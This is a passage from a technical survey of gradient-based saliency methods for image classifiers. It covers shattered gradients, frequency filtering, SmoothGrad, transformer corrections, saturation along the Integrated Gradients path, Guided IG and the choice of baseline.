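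Multiplying out the matrices gives each pixel's derivative as a sum over paths that run from the pixel to the class score through one unit per layer. A path contributes the product of its weights if all its units are on, and zero otherwise. Neighbouring pixels are multiplied by different weights of the same first-layer filters. Since an edge filter has positive weights next to negative ones, the derivative can change sign from one pixel to the next even if both pixels have the same colour.

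Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017), in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, studied how the jumps accumulate with depth. They first computed the derivative of untrained networks that take a single number as input and have 200 ReLU units in each hidden layer, at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, the derivative looked like a random walk, in which neighbouring values are close. With 24 layers, it looked like white noise, in which neighbouring values are uncorrelated, and they call this change shattering.

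Counting paths explains it. Suppose each image turns on half the units in every layer, and any two images have a quarter of the units in common. A given path through $L$ layers is then open for one image with probability $1/2^L$ and for both with probability $1/4^L$. With random weights, different paths are uncorrelated, so only the shared paths make the two gradients similar. Their correlation is

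$$\frac{1/4^L}{1/2^L}=\frac1{2^L}$$

which is about 0.001 after ten layers.

A skip connection adds a layer's input to its output, so the signal can bypass the layer for every image. The skip connection and the layer each contribute 1 to the variance of the gradient, but they contribute 1 and 1/2 to the covariance, so the correlation is multiplied by 3/4 at each layer instead of 1/2. The decline is still exponential and leaves a correlation of 0.06 after ten layers. Practical residual networks (ResNets) also use batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's values to a standard mean and spread. With batch normalisation and each layer's contribution multiplied by a factor $\beta$, the correlation falls only as about $1/(\beta\sqrt L)$, where $L$ is the number of layers. For 100 layers, the theory gives a correlation of 0.7 at $\beta=0.1$ and 0.1 at $\beta=1$. The same contrast appeared in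 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 photographs, where the structure in the gradients of plain networks disappeared with depth, while a 50-layer ResNet kept much of it.

The theory covers untrained networks, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect shattering to decrease during training. The theory also compares gradients at two different images rather than at two pixels in one map. A network's gradient could in principle change abruptly between images but vary smoothly across the pixels of each image.

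In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) moved one photograph a short way in a random direction, too little for a person to notice. A trained classifier labelled every image along the way correctly, but the derivatives for one pixel's red, green and blue values fluctuated strongly. The team also noticed that a few pixels have far larger derivatives than the rest, so a map can come out almost entirely black unless the software caps the scores at about the 99th percentile. Some of the "isolated dots" that people complain about are therefore due to the colour scale.

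### High frequencies and max-pooling

Fourier analysis measures a map's roughness by splitting it into waves, with low frequencies for broad patches and high frequencies for changes from one pixel to the next. In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2024) computed average spectra over 1,000 images for many attribution methods on three ImageNet classifiers: ResNet50V2, the newer convolutional network ConvNeXt, and a vision transformer (ViT). Gradient-based maps had more power at high frequencies than maps from query-based methods, which alter parts of the image and record how the output changes.

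This comparison is a little unfair because a method that hides one square at a time gives every pixel in the square the same score, which makes its maps smooth regardless of the network. Experiments on where the high frequencies arise inside the networks were more informative.

Max-pooling shrinks an image-like layer, typically by keeping only the largest value in each block of four. During backpropagation, the largest value receives the entire derivative and the other three receive zero. Average-pooling would give each of the four a quarter. After several max-pooling steps, the zeros produce a checkerboard pattern in the gradient.

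Muzellec and colleagues traced the gradient's frequency spectrum backwards through a ResNet50 and found a jump in high-frequency power at each downsampling step. An untrained copy showed much the same profile, so the pattern comes from the architecture rather than training. Substituting average-pooling reduced the high-frequency power but did not eliminate it. VGG16, an older network, behaved similarly, though its convolutions between pooling steps smoothed the gradient somewhat. A stride (the distance between neighbouring blocks) of 1 added less high-frequency content than a stride of 2, but going from 2 to 4 made little difference.

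Their remedy, FORGrad, removes all frequencies above a cut-off from the gradient before a method turns it into a map. For each network and method, they chose the cut-off that gave the best faithfulness score on 1,280 images and tested it on other images. The score is the area under the insertion curve minus the area under the deletion curve, so higher is better. The table shows the scores before and after filtering. It includes RISE, a query-based method that hides random parts of the image, for comparison.

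| Method | ResNet50V2 | ConvNeXt | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla Gradient | 0.18 → 0.28 | −0.01 → 0.06 | 0.09 → 0.10 |
| IG | 0.24 → 0.31 | 0.11 → 0.07 | 0.19 → 0.21 |
| RISE (unfiltered) | 0.41 | 0.13 | 0.18 |

On the ResNet, filtering closed almost half of the gap between Vanilla Gradient and RISE. Filtered Vanilla Gradient produced 100 maps in 0.9 seconds, while RISE took 626 seconds. The gain on the ViT was small, which fits the diagnosis, because a ViT has no max-pooling. Filtering made IG worse on ConvNeXt, even though the tuning options included no filtering.

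The team tuned the filter on the same kind of score that they report, so other checks matter. A second measure, μFidelity, correlates the scores of random sets of pixels with the drop in output when those pixels are removed. On ResNet50, the filter hardly changed it (from 0.40 to 0.39 for Vanilla Gradient and from 0.39 to 0.38 for IG). Muzellec and colleagues attribute this to the measure's bias towards high frequencies. Their evidence is that meaningless maps scored 0.31 when made of scattered dots and 0.14 when made of smooth blobs. IG's improvement also depends on how pixels are deleted. When the team filled the gaps with random noise instead of a constant, IG rose only from 0.06 to 0.07, while Vanilla Gradient still gained as much as before.

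On deletion, where lower is better, Vanilla Gradient scored 0.127 and randomly scattered dots scored 0.138. Its ranking of pixels was hardly better than chance at finding the ones whose removal most harms the classification. It beat the random dots by much more on insertion, scoring 0.316 against 0.179.

Filtering works partly by pooling the scores of neighbouring pixels, which helps reveal parts of objects that are faint only because a fixed total is spread over many pixels. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) describes a simpler version, blurring the finished IG map. Its test places images of different classes in a grid and measures how much of the score falls on the image of the class being explained. Blurring increased this share considerably, especially in networks without batch normalisation, though some of the score leaked into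 neighbouring cells. Both methods lose fine detail, so a blurred map may show that a dog's head matters but not which edge of the ear does.

### Whether the fine detail is an error

Muzellec and colleagues call the high frequencies artefacts. Their main argument is a test of the gradient as a prediction. For a small change $\varepsilon$ to the image, the class score should be close to

$$f(x+\varepsilon)\approx f(x)+\varepsilon\cdot\nabla f(x)$$

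They replaced the gradient with filtered versions, and the prediction stayed almost as accurate even when only the lowest frequencies were left. It was much less accurate when they shuffled the gradient's entries or replaced the gradient with random noise or zeros. They concluded that the high frequencies are uninformative and can count as noise.

That conclusion goes too far, because the result depends on which changes to the image one tries. Slightly brightening the whole image changes only the lowest frequency, so the filtered gradient predicts the effect as well as the full gradient does. But if the image moves a small distance $t$ along $g_h$, the part of the gradient that the filter removes, the class score changes by about $t\lVert g_h\rVert$, while the filtered gradient predicts no change. Backpropagation computes derivatives exactly, and in max-pooling a tiny change to one of the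 three smaller values does not affect the output. A network with average-pooling has a smoother gradient because it computes a different function, so its maps cannot show that the original network's maps were wrong.

A rough gradient may thus accurately describe a rough function. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues, 2025) argues for this reading. It proves, under simplifying assumptions, that sharp changes in the network's function appear as high spatial frequencies in its gradient when neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, as they are in photographs. The proof relies on an idealised theory of very wide networks, but small trained networks followed the prediction. Replacing their standard ReLU with a smoothed one cut the average frequency of the Vanilla Gradient map by about half.

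The other measurements by Mehrpanah's team are less consistent with shattering. Depth had little effect on the spectrum, skip connections had only a slight effect, and batch normalisation made the gradient considerably rougher. However, Balduzzi and colleagues compared gradients across images in untrained networks, while Mehrpanah's team compared pixels within maps of trained networks, most of them only three to five layers deep. Shattering is therefore not a proven cause of noisy maps in a modern ResNet.

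In late 2025 it was still unclear whether the noise encodes real features of the model or comes from the method (*Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, 2025). *Frequency-Aware Model Parameter Explorer* (2025) presents a method that can emphasise either high or low frequencies and sets the boundary between them separately for each image. That seems more sensible than discarding one band in every image, since whiskers and fur are high-frequency features too.

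### Averaging over noisy copies

SmoothGrad, the remedy that Smilkov and colleagues proposed, is older and simpler than filtering. It adds random noise to the image several times, computes a gradient map for each copy and averages the maps:

$$\mathrm{SG}(x)=\frac1n\sum_{k=1}^{n}\nabla f(x+\delta_k),\qquad \delta_k\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2)$$

SmoothGrad averages the gradients from noisy copies of an image. About 50 copies are enough, with noise of 10 to 20% of the image's range of values. The averaging also works with IG. Smilkov and colleagues inspected 200 randomly chosen images and found SmoothGrad's maps consistently more coherent than those of Vanilla Gradient and IG, but they did not test this quantitatively. They conjectured that the fluctuations in the gradient are essentially meaningless, but acknowledged that scattered pixels might be central to the network's decision.

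A function of one pixel illustrates the effect of averaging. Let $f(x)=x+0.02\sin(200x)$. The sine term never changes the output by more than 0.02, but it makes the derivative, $1+4\cos(200x)$, swing between −3 and 5. Averaging the derivative over Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ multiplies the cosine term by $e^{-(200\sigma)^2/2}$. The averaged derivative still varies between about 0.46 and 1.54 when $\sigma=0.01$, but is almost exactly 1 when $\sigma=0.1$.

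The average, 1, correctly describes the effect of changing the pixel from black to white, but the raw derivative is the right measure of the effect of the next very small change. Sarpong and Commey point out that the signed average is the gradient of a different model, the original blurred over nearby images. Averaging absolute values instead, as some programs do, does not give the gradient of any smoothed model, and completeness is usually lost as well.

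*Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative* (2018) instead expands SmoothGrad's average into a series of higher derivatives. According to Wang and colleagues, it concludes that SmoothGrad does not smooth the gradient at all. For a smooth function the two descriptions agree, because blurring a gradient is the same as adding a series of correction terms to it. In a ReLU network, however, every second or higher derivative is zero away from the kinks, so the series would leave the gradient unchanged, while the actual average changes whenever the noise switches a unit. Sarpong and Commey's description is therefore safer for ReLU networks.

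*On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour, 2025) explains why the noise level matters so much. Differentiating multiplies a ripple by its frequency, as the factor of 200 did above, which exaggerates fast variation, while noise suppresses it. Together they let through a middle band of frequencies, whose position depends on $\sigma$. (These frequencies run along a pixel's brightness and not across the picture, although the paper found that the two tend to go together.) For the variant that averages squared gradients, the paper proves that two noise levels can give contradictory maps of the same image, so a user who tries several levels and keeps the most convincing map is choosing what the explanation shows.

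The noisy copies may also be poor evidence about the original. Adding noise pushes some pixels beyond the valid range of brightness, and *AdaptGrad* (2024) reports that up to 12.6% of values fall outside it. *Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad* (2026) lists unfamiliar inputs and sensitivity to the noise level among SmoothGrad's known weaknesses. *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (2025) avoids sampling by softening the units' on-off decisions in the backward calculation. This is faster, but the result again describes a modified network.

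Measurements by Muzellec and colleagues suggest that the gradient's fluctuations carry some information about which pixels matter. VarGrad, a relative of SmoothGrad, maps the variance of each pixel's score over the noisy copies rather than the average. A map of pure error should be nearly worthless, but VarGrad had a faithfulness score of 0.36 on ResNet50, against 0.23 for SmoothGrad, and 0.16 against 0.11 on the ViT. On ConvNeXt it did worse than SmoothGrad, with −0.09 against 0.02. In two of the three networks, then, the gradient fluctuates most at pixels that matter to the prediction, even if its sign in any one copy means little. Filtering raised SmoothGrad's score on ResNet50 from 0.23 to 0.37 but did not improve VarGrad's.

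Averaging smooths maps more in some networks than in others. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues measured the average spatial frequency of maps for 1,000 images. Compared with Vanilla Gradient, SmoothGrad lowered it by more than a quarter in a small convolutional network, about 6% in a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, and less than 1% in a ViT. IG's maps were about as rough as Vanilla Gradient's in all three networks, possibly in part because IG multiplies the averaged derivatives by the pixel values, which brings the photograph's own edges and texture into the map.

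### Vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches, turns each patch into a list of numbers, and combines information across patches through attention. For each patch, an attention layer computes a weight for each of the others and takes the weighted average. The transformer's gradient is fairly smooth, so roughness is unlikely to be the main reason gradient maps of transformers are often poor.

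*LibraGrad* (Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar, 2024) traces the problem to steps that multiply or divide one variable by another. In a ReLU network, if you multiply each pixel value and each offset by its derivative, the results add up exactly to the class score. Multiplication and division break this rule. At $(1,1)$, both $x_1x_2$ and $x_1/x_2$ equal 1, but the inputs times their derivatives add up to 2 for the product and 0 for the quotient.

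In transformers, attention multiplies weights by values, and some layers multiply two branches of the network together. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean from a patch's numbers and divides them by their standard deviation. Doubling all the numbers leaves its output almost unchanged, so multiplying each number by its derivative and adding the results gives almost zero, however important the patch is. The backward pass therefore overcounts routes through the multiplications and nearly cancels those through layer normalisation.

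LibraGrad changes the backward pass but not the prediction. It treats the attention weights, the divisor in layer normalisation and the gates in activation functions as constants. Where two branches are multiplied, it halves the gradient passed back to each. For $x_1x_2$, this splits the attribution equally between the two inputs, as IG does.

Mehri and colleagues tested the correction on seven transformers, most of them large, using a deletion score in which higher is better. The correction raised Gradient×Input from 30.7 to 45.1 on average. Uncorrected IG scored 32.1, not far above a random map's 25.4. FullGrad+, which sums contributions from every layer and from the offsets, rose from 40.6 to 64.2 with the correction. The corrected maps also matched the outlines of objects much better. On X-ray images, however, the correction lowered Gradient×Input from 25.5 to 21.6 on the one model the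 team tested.

The correction for layer normalisation mattered most. In a transformer called EVA2-S, the fully corrected FullGrad+ scored 71.7, and the uncorrected method scored 48.0. Leaving out the layer normalisation correction lowered the score from 71.7 to 49.9, while leaving out the attention correction lowered it by only 6.5 points. The layer normalisation correction also helped in MLP-Mixer, a network without attention.

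In theory, this imbalance should not affect IG, because completeness holds for transformers too. But 50 steps were too few, and IG's scores missed the required total by 6.2 on average, compared with 8.3 for Gradient×Input. Mehri and colleagues prove that no fixed number of steps can rule out such errors.

The ordinary gradient of a transformer is the correct derivative of the class score, although they describe it as distorted. Like SmoothGrad, the corrected version measures something different, in this case how much each patch contributes if the attention weights stay fixed. That is often closer to what a user wants to know, and the deletion scores support this. But the corrected map leaves out joint effects that work by changing the attention weights. If a pair of ears makes the network attend to the muzzle, for example, the map gives the ears no credit for that.

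## Measurements along the integration path

Sundararajan and colleagues designed IG to avoid saturation by including gradients from the part of the path where the class score rises. But the path also includes a part where the score has levelled off, and IG weights every step equally. In a real network, gradients from the level part may therefore dominate the map.

### Splitting the path at 90% of the rise

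In *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020) measured how much each part of the path contributes to the IG map, using 2,500 ImageNet images and three classifiers. They followed the straight path from a baseline of zeros to each image in 200 steps and found the point where the class score had made 90% of its rise. The ordinary IG map is the sum of Left IG, the part of the integral before that point, and Right IG, the part after it. By completeness, the scores in Left IG add up to 90% of the rise and those in Right IG to the remaining 10%.

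| Average over 2,500 images | Inception-v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the 90% point (0 = baseline, 1 = image) | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.49 |
| Sum of absolute scores, Right IG divided by Left IG | 2.5 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Cosine similarity, Left IG and Right IG | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.47 |
| Cosine similarity, Left IG and full IG | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Cosine similarity, Right IG and full IG | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
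| Deletion result, Left IG | 0.284 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Deletion result, Right IG | 0.157 | 0.088 | 0.081 |
| Deletion result, full IG | 0.249 | 0.146 | 0.128 |

Cosine similarity is 1 for two maps that differ only in scale and 0 for two that have nothing in common. In all three networks, the full map is more similar to Right IG than to Left IG, so an IG map mostly shows gradients from the stretch where the class score hardly changes. The problem remains when the split is moved to 99% of the rise. In Inception-v3, the last 1% takes up half the path and still contributes 1.6 times as much as everything before it.

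The length of the flat stretch explains part of its weight. In Inception-v3, the flat stretch is about 2.6 times as long as the rising stretch, close to the ratio of the scores. In VGG-19, however, the two stretches are about equally long and Right IG is still 1.8 times as large, even though Miglani and colleagues found that individual gradients are smaller once the score has levelled off. Perhaps the gradients on the flat stretch are more alike, so they add up instead of cancelling out.

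The deletion test set pixels to zero in steps of 10%, once from the top of the ranking and once from the bottom, and measured the area between the two curves. A larger area is better, and an area of zero would mean that the ranking carried no information. Left IG's area was 11 to 17% larger than full IG's, and Left IG was also the most stable of the three methods under small random changes to the image. Right IG had the smallest area and was the least stable, but its area was still more than half that of Left IG. The flat stretch therefore contains some information about which pixels matter.

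In Inception-v3, Left IG typically uses images with less than 28% of the photograph's contrast, so it explains how the network came to recognise a faint copy of the photograph. This is reasonable if the network uses the same evidence at full contrast, but the low similarity between Left IG and Right IG suggests that it may not.

These measurements are of the class score before the softmax. If a program explains the probability $p$ instead, the softmax multiplies the gradient of the class score by $p(1-p)$, leaving aside the terms for other classes. This factor is 0.25 at $p=0.5$ and about 0.01 at $p=0.99$, so the flat stretch contributes much less when $p$ is close to 1. This reduction does not occur if the probability levels off at a middling value. Miglani and colleagues advise users to plot the output and the size of the gradient along the path before trusting an IG map.

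### Large scores that cancel

Right IG can have large scores and a tiny sum because positive and negative scores cancel. If the class score rises by 1, the absolute scores in Left IG add up to at least 0.9, so in Inception-v3 those in Right IG must add up to about 2.3 or more on average. Since their signed sum is only 0.1, the positive scores must total at least 1.2 and the negative scores −1.1 or lower.

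A function of two pixels shows how this happens. Let

$$f=\min(1,\,x_1+x_2)+2(x_1-x_2)$$

with the image at $(1,1)$ and a black baseline. The straight path brightens both pixels equally, so the second term stays at zero and $f$ rises to 1 by the halfway point, then stays there. The gradient is $(3,-1)$ on the first half and $(2,-2)$ on the second. The first half contributes scores of 1.5 and −0.5, and the second half contributes 1 and −1. The second half explains no change in $f$ at all, yet its absolute scores add up to 2, exactly as many as those of the first half.

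These opposing scores are correct, because blackening the first pixel lowers $f$ from 1 to −1 and blackening the second raises it to 3. The function looks flat only because the path changes both pixels together. Edge filters also compute differences between neighbouring pixels, so some of the positive and negative speckle in a real IG map may reflect the pixels' actual effects on the classifier.

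Salek and Enguehard (2025), in *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks*, take the opposite view and propose an axiom that forbids cancellation by requiring the absolute scores to add up to the absolute change in the class score. They offer a proof that a path method satisfies this axiom exactly when it follows a geodesic, here the path along which the class score changes least in total, but the function $x_1-x_2$ is a counterexample. Its derivatives are 1 and −1 everywhere, so every path from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$ gives those two scores. Their absolute values add up to 2, although the function has the same value at both endpoints.

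### The diagnosis behind Guided IG

*Guided Integrated Gradients* (Kapishnikov, Venugopalan et al., 2021) traced the noise to the same mismatch between the gradient and the path. The gradient was an order of magnitude longer than its component along the path, which is the part that changes the class score. In one example, the output hardly changed over the last 70% of the path, while the gradient remained large.

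A big gap is normal with 150,528 inputs, because a randomly oriented gradient has a component of only about 1/388 of its length along any given line. For a photograph of a house finch, Kapishnikov and colleagues compared the gradients at three points of the path with those at all the other steps. The gradients were correlated, so their components perpendicular to the path accumulated in the map. If those components had pointed in unrelated directions, averaging 200 of them would have shrunk them by a factor of about 14, and the gap would have done little harm.

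*Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) proves that its method has a lower variance than IG by assuming that the noise at different points of the path is uncorrelated. Kapishnikov and colleagues saw correlated noise, though in only one photograph. The correlation also weakens the case for calling the stray components noise, because a component that persists over much of the path is a stable property of the network. Kapishnikov and colleagues call such a component spurious because it falls on pixels outside the object, but a classifier may use the background.

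### How Guided IG chooses its path

Guided IG lets the path depend on the network. Ideally it would find the path with the smallest total of absolute contributions,

$$\sum_i\int_0^1\left|\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\,\frac{d\gamma_i}{d\alpha}\right|d\alpha$$

where $\gamma_i(\alpha)$ is the value of pixel $i$ at step $\alpha$. Finding that path would require knowing the class score at every possible image, so Guided IG makes a greedy choice at each step:

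1. Compute the gradient at the current image, starting from the baseline.
2. Among the pixels that have not reached their final values, select the 10% with the smallest absolute derivatives.
3. Move only those pixels towards their final values, and add to each one's score its derivative times the distance it moved.
4. Repeat until every pixel matches the photograph.

Each step covers an equal share of the total distance. If the selected pixels reach their final values before the step has covered its share, the program selects the next 10% using the same gradient. Because each image on the path depends on the previous gradient, the steps cannot run in parallel. Salek and Enguehard measured about five seconds per image for Guided IG and one second for IG.

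In the example above, the derivatives at the black baseline are 3 and −1, so the second pixel moves first and gets a score of −1. The sum $x_1+x_2$ has then reached the cap, and the first pixel moves with a derivative of 2. Guided IG gives scores of $(2,-1)$, while IG gives $(2.5,-1.5)$. Both pairs add up to 1, but the scores cancel less with Guided IG.

The greedy path can stray far from the straight line and pass through images unlike anything in the training data. Anchors limit this by forcing the path to return to the line at set points. With 20 anchors, the program divides the line into 21 segments and runs Guided IG on each. More anchors bring the result closer to IG.

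### What the first experiments found

Kapishnikov and colleagues tested the maps on about 4,000 ImageNet photographs for each of three networks, 5,000 photographs from the Open Images collection, and 165 retina images from a test for diabetic eye disease. The table shows how well the scores separated the pixels that people had marked as relevant from the rest, where 0.5 is chance. The edge detector does not use the classifier.

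| Test (black baseline where needed) | Edge detector | Vanilla Gradient | IG | Guided IG, no anchors | Guided IG, 20 anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, MobileNet | 0.611 | 0.614 | 0.629 | 0.705 | 0.691 |
| ImageNet, Inception | 0.610 | 0.634 | 0.655 | 0.712 | 0.696 |
| ImageNet, ResNet | 0.611 | 0.650 | 0.669 | 0.711 | 0.706 |
| Open Images | 0.606 | 0.505 | 0.557 | 0.630 | 0.624 |
| Retina | 0.643 | 0.801 | 0.833 | 0.619 | 0.863 |

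Guided IG did better than IG on ordinary photographs. On the retina images, Guided IG without anchors did worse than the edge detector, but with anchors it did better than IG. The edge detector scored higher than IG on Open Images even though it doesn't use the network, so a map's agreement with human outlines doesn't show that it contains information about the network.

A second test, which used no human outlines, revealed the highlighted regions of an image first and measured how quickly the classifier's confidence returned. Guided IG without anchors scored only 0.006 to 0.021 higher than IG on the three ImageNet networks, and it scored lower on Open Images (0.634 against 0.694). With 40 anchors, it scored 0.04 to 0.05 higher than IG in all four cases. On natural photographs, the version with 40 anchors did best on this test, although a different version matched human outlines best.

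Because no correct map is known, Kapishnikov and colleagues also tested the methods on closed paths, which run from an image through two random points and back to the same image. They argued that every pixel should get a score of zero, because each closed path has a reverse that cancels it. Over 10,000 closed paths, Guided IG's mean squared error was 3.6 to 5.2 times smaller than IG's. This is weak evidence of accuracy, because a method that gives smaller scores everywhere also has a smaller error on this test.

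Combining each method with SmoothGrad narrowed the difference. On ImageNet, smoothed IG matched human outlines about as well as smoothed Guided IG without anchors (0.773 against 0.776 on Inception), probably because smoothing and guiding the path remove much of the same fluctuation. Adding 20 anchors raised the smoothed Guided IG score to 0.795.

### Real influence on a low-gradient path

A pixel has a large derivative when the class score depends on it strongly, so a path that avoids large derivatives may avoid evidence. For example, if the class score is $x_1x_2$ and the image is $(1,2)$, IG with a black baseline gives each pixel an attribution of 1. Guided IG starts by moving both pixels, because both derivatives are zero at the baseline. The second pixel moves faster because it is brighter in the photograph, so the first pixel's derivative becomes the larger one. Guided IG then finishes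 moving the second pixel while its derivative is still close to zero, and moves the first pixel afterward with a derivative of 2. In the limit of very small steps, the attributions are $(2,0)$, so the second pixel gets no credit even though blackening it would reduce the class score to zero.

The result is also unstable. At $(1,1)$ each pixel gets half. At $(1,\,1.01)$ the first pixel gets everything, and at $(1.01,\,1)$ the second does.

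The effect is worse for features made of many pixels. If the score is the product of 400 pixels with slightly different brightnesses, a version of Guided IG that moved one pixel at a time would finish the brightest first and give nearly the whole score to the dimmest. IG spreads the score so thinly that the feature is hard to see, while Guided IG would produce a bright dot that is easier to see but misrepresents the feature as a single pixel. Real networks are less extreme than a pure product, and moving pixels in groups softens the effect, but a method can still make a map cleaner by arbitrarily assigning a joint effect to a few of the pixels involved.

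Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explicitly aim for concentrated scores in *Path Choice Matters for Clear Attribution in Path Methods*. Their method, SAMP, looks for the path that makes the scores as unequal as possible. It approximates this path by moving the pixels with the largest expected contribution first, which is roughly the reverse of Guided IG's rule. They prefer scores of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to scores of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, partly for aesthetic reasons. For the 400-pixel product, switching on one pixel at a time gives the whole score to whichever pixel comes last, so the most concentrated map is again a single dot in an arbitrary place.

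*IG2* (2024) builds its path by following the gradient step by step to avoid flat regions. *FRInGe* (2026) lists other path methods, including one that follows the direction of steepest ascent. *An exploration of the influence of path choice in game-theoretic attribution algorithms* (2020) concludes that users must interpret each map in light of the path used to produce it. *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* (2021) favors keeping the straight line, the simplest path, unless there is a justification for using another.

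### Which axioms survive

Guided IG satisfies completeness, because the scores along any path add up to the change in the class score. It gives a score of zero to pixels the network ignores, and it gives the same map for any two networks with the same outputs. Kapishnikov and colleagues also prove that it respects symmetry. Two interchangeable pixels with equal values have equal derivatives, so the algorithm always selects both or neither.

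It loses linearity. For $x_1x_2$ at $(1,2)$ it gives $(2,0)$, and for $3x_2$ it gives $(0,6)$, so linearity requires $(2,6)$ for their sum. But in the sum, the second pixel's derivative is at least 3 from the start, so the first pixel moves first, without changing the output, and the attributions are $(0,8)$. As a result, subtracting the map for "cat" from the map for "dog" no longer explains the difference between the two class scores.

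Guided IG does not satisfy linearity, so the theorems that favour fixed paths do not apply to it. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) showed that the original uniqueness claim was false for deep networks and repaired it with an extra axiom: if increasing a pixel never lowers the output, no pixel may get a negative score. The repaired theorem covers methods that satisfy linearity and shows that they average over paths chosen without regard to the network, whereas Guided IG adapts its path to the network. This matters only to users who need linearity, and few people reading a single heatmap do.

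### Weighting the steps instead of bending the path

Another way to reduce the effect of saturation is to keep the straight-line path but give less weight to steps where the class score is flat. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (Walker, Jha and colleagues, 2023) multiplies each gradient by the slope of the class score at that point, so a step on which the score does not change adds nothing. Walker and colleagues state that the method keeps IG's axioms, but it does not satisfy completeness. For the one-pixel function $2x$, the gradient and the slope are both 2, so the method gives an attribution of 4, although the function rises by only 2 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1.

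Yang, Wang and Bilgic (2023), in *IDGI*, split each step into a part along the gradient and a part at right angles to it. The second part leaves the class score unchanged, so they call it the noise direction and discard it. Each pixel receives a share of the score change $d$ in proportion to its squared derivative:

$$\text{score}_i \mathrel{+}= \frac{g_i^2}{\sum_j g_j^2}\,d$$

Here $g_i$ is the derivative for pixel $i$. The method keeps completeness but, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge, gives up linearity. It also fails to distinguish evidence for a class from evidence against it, because squares are never negative. In the example where the second pixel lowers the class score, the gradient on the rising half of the path is $(3,-1)$, and IDGI gives the pixels scores of 0.9 and 0.1. The second pixel therefore appears to support the class weakly, although blackening it would triple the class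 score.

### Cleaner maps in later comparisons

Later teams disagree about whether Guided IG identifies important pixels better than IG. Walker and colleagues compared the methods on 5,000 ImageNet images and three networks. On a ResNet101, the deletion score, where lower is better, was 0.181 for IG, 0.155 for Guided IG, 0.148 for Left IG and 0.108 for their own method. Guided IG and Left IG both beat IG on all three networks. Salek and Enguehard found Guided IG slightly worse than IG on 100 photographs. Masking the pixels Guided IG ranked highest reduced the class probability by 0.20 on their summary measure, compared with 0.21 for IG and 0.16 for a random ranking. Their geodesic method reached 0.27 but took 14 minutes per image.

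*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (Myana, Jha and Wu, 2026) compares noise with faithfulness most directly. Its noise measure is a small filter that responds to abrupt differences between neighbouring scores and ignores smooth changes. On each of six ImageNet networks, three of them transformers, Guided IG's maps were less noisy than IG's but did worse on deletion. They also overlapped less with the object. On a ResNet101, Guided IG's deletion score was 0.577 and IG's was 0.388 (lower is better). Guided IG was ahead on insertion for two of the six networks. Myana and colleagues think Guided IG discards informative gradients along with the noise.

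Walker's team and Myana's both used a ResNet101, so the architecture does not explain why their deletion results disagree. Their trained weights and deletion procedures differed, and IG used 50 steps in the earlier test and 200 in the later one, which may have improved IG's result. Guided IG's advantage therefore depends on such details.

Results for the other methods in the 2026 test also show that noise and faithfulness do not always improve together. IDGI beat IG at deletion on all six networks, which supports the idea that steps on the flat stretch harm the ranking, but its maps overlapped less with the object than IG's on all six. Myana and colleagues' method spreads each step's score change more evenly over the pixels. Compared with IDGI on the ResNet101, it reduced the measured noise variance by a factor of more than ten million, but its deletion score was slightly worse (0.327 against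 0.321).

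## Comparisons of baselines and of other routes to the image

Guided IG changes the route to the image, but the user still has to choose a baseline, and most choose black. A two-pixel edge detector shows how much the map depends on that choice. Let $f=\max(0,\,x_1-x_2)$, and let the image be $(1,0)$, a bright pixel beside a dark one.

| Baseline | Pixel values | IG scores | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|---|
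| Black | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | 0 |
| White | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | 0 |
| Mid-grey | (1/2, 1/2) | (1/2, 1/2) | 0 |
| Reversed edge | (0, 1) | (1/2, 1/2) | 1 |

With the black baseline, the bright pixel gets the whole score, as before. With the white baseline, only the dark pixel changes along the path, so it gets the whole score. With the mid-grey baseline, each pixel changes by half of the range, and the two share the score. The detector's output is 0 at every baseline in the table and 1 at the image, so all four maps satisfy completeness, and nothing about the network gives a reason to prefer one map over another.

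Whether an edge counts as an interaction between pixels depends on the baseline, even though mid-grey and the reversed edge give the same map. From mid-grey, brightening the left pixel alone raises the output to 1/2, as does darkening the right pixel alone. From the reversed edge, either change alone leaves the two pixels equal and the output at zero, so the whole effect comes from making both changes together.

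### Pixels that match the baseline

IG's formula contains the factor $x_i-x'_i$, so a pixel with the same value in the image and the baseline always scores zero, however strongly the network depends on it. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) shows this for Inception V4, an ImageNet classifier. With a black baseline, the IG map of a killer whale leaves out the black parts of the whale. In the paper's medical example, a blood sugar level of zero would be fatal, but IG with a baseline of zero gives it no credit for a model's prediction that the patient is at high risk.

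Sundararajan and colleagues knew that Integrated Gradients gives zero attribution to pixels that match the baseline. In a sense this is what a baseline is for, since a missing feature should get no credit. But a black baseline also treats a black fin as missing when it is present in the image. Zero attribution for matching pixels also makes maps sparser. If 60% of a photograph is exactly black, a black baseline gives all those pixels zero, and the map's Gini index is at least 0.6 whatever the network computes.

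### What each baseline treats as missing

With a baseline of any single colour, Integrated Gradients gives no attribution to pixels of that colour, so Sturmfels and colleagues considered several alternatives. The table also includes the mean colour, which other researchers use as a baseline.

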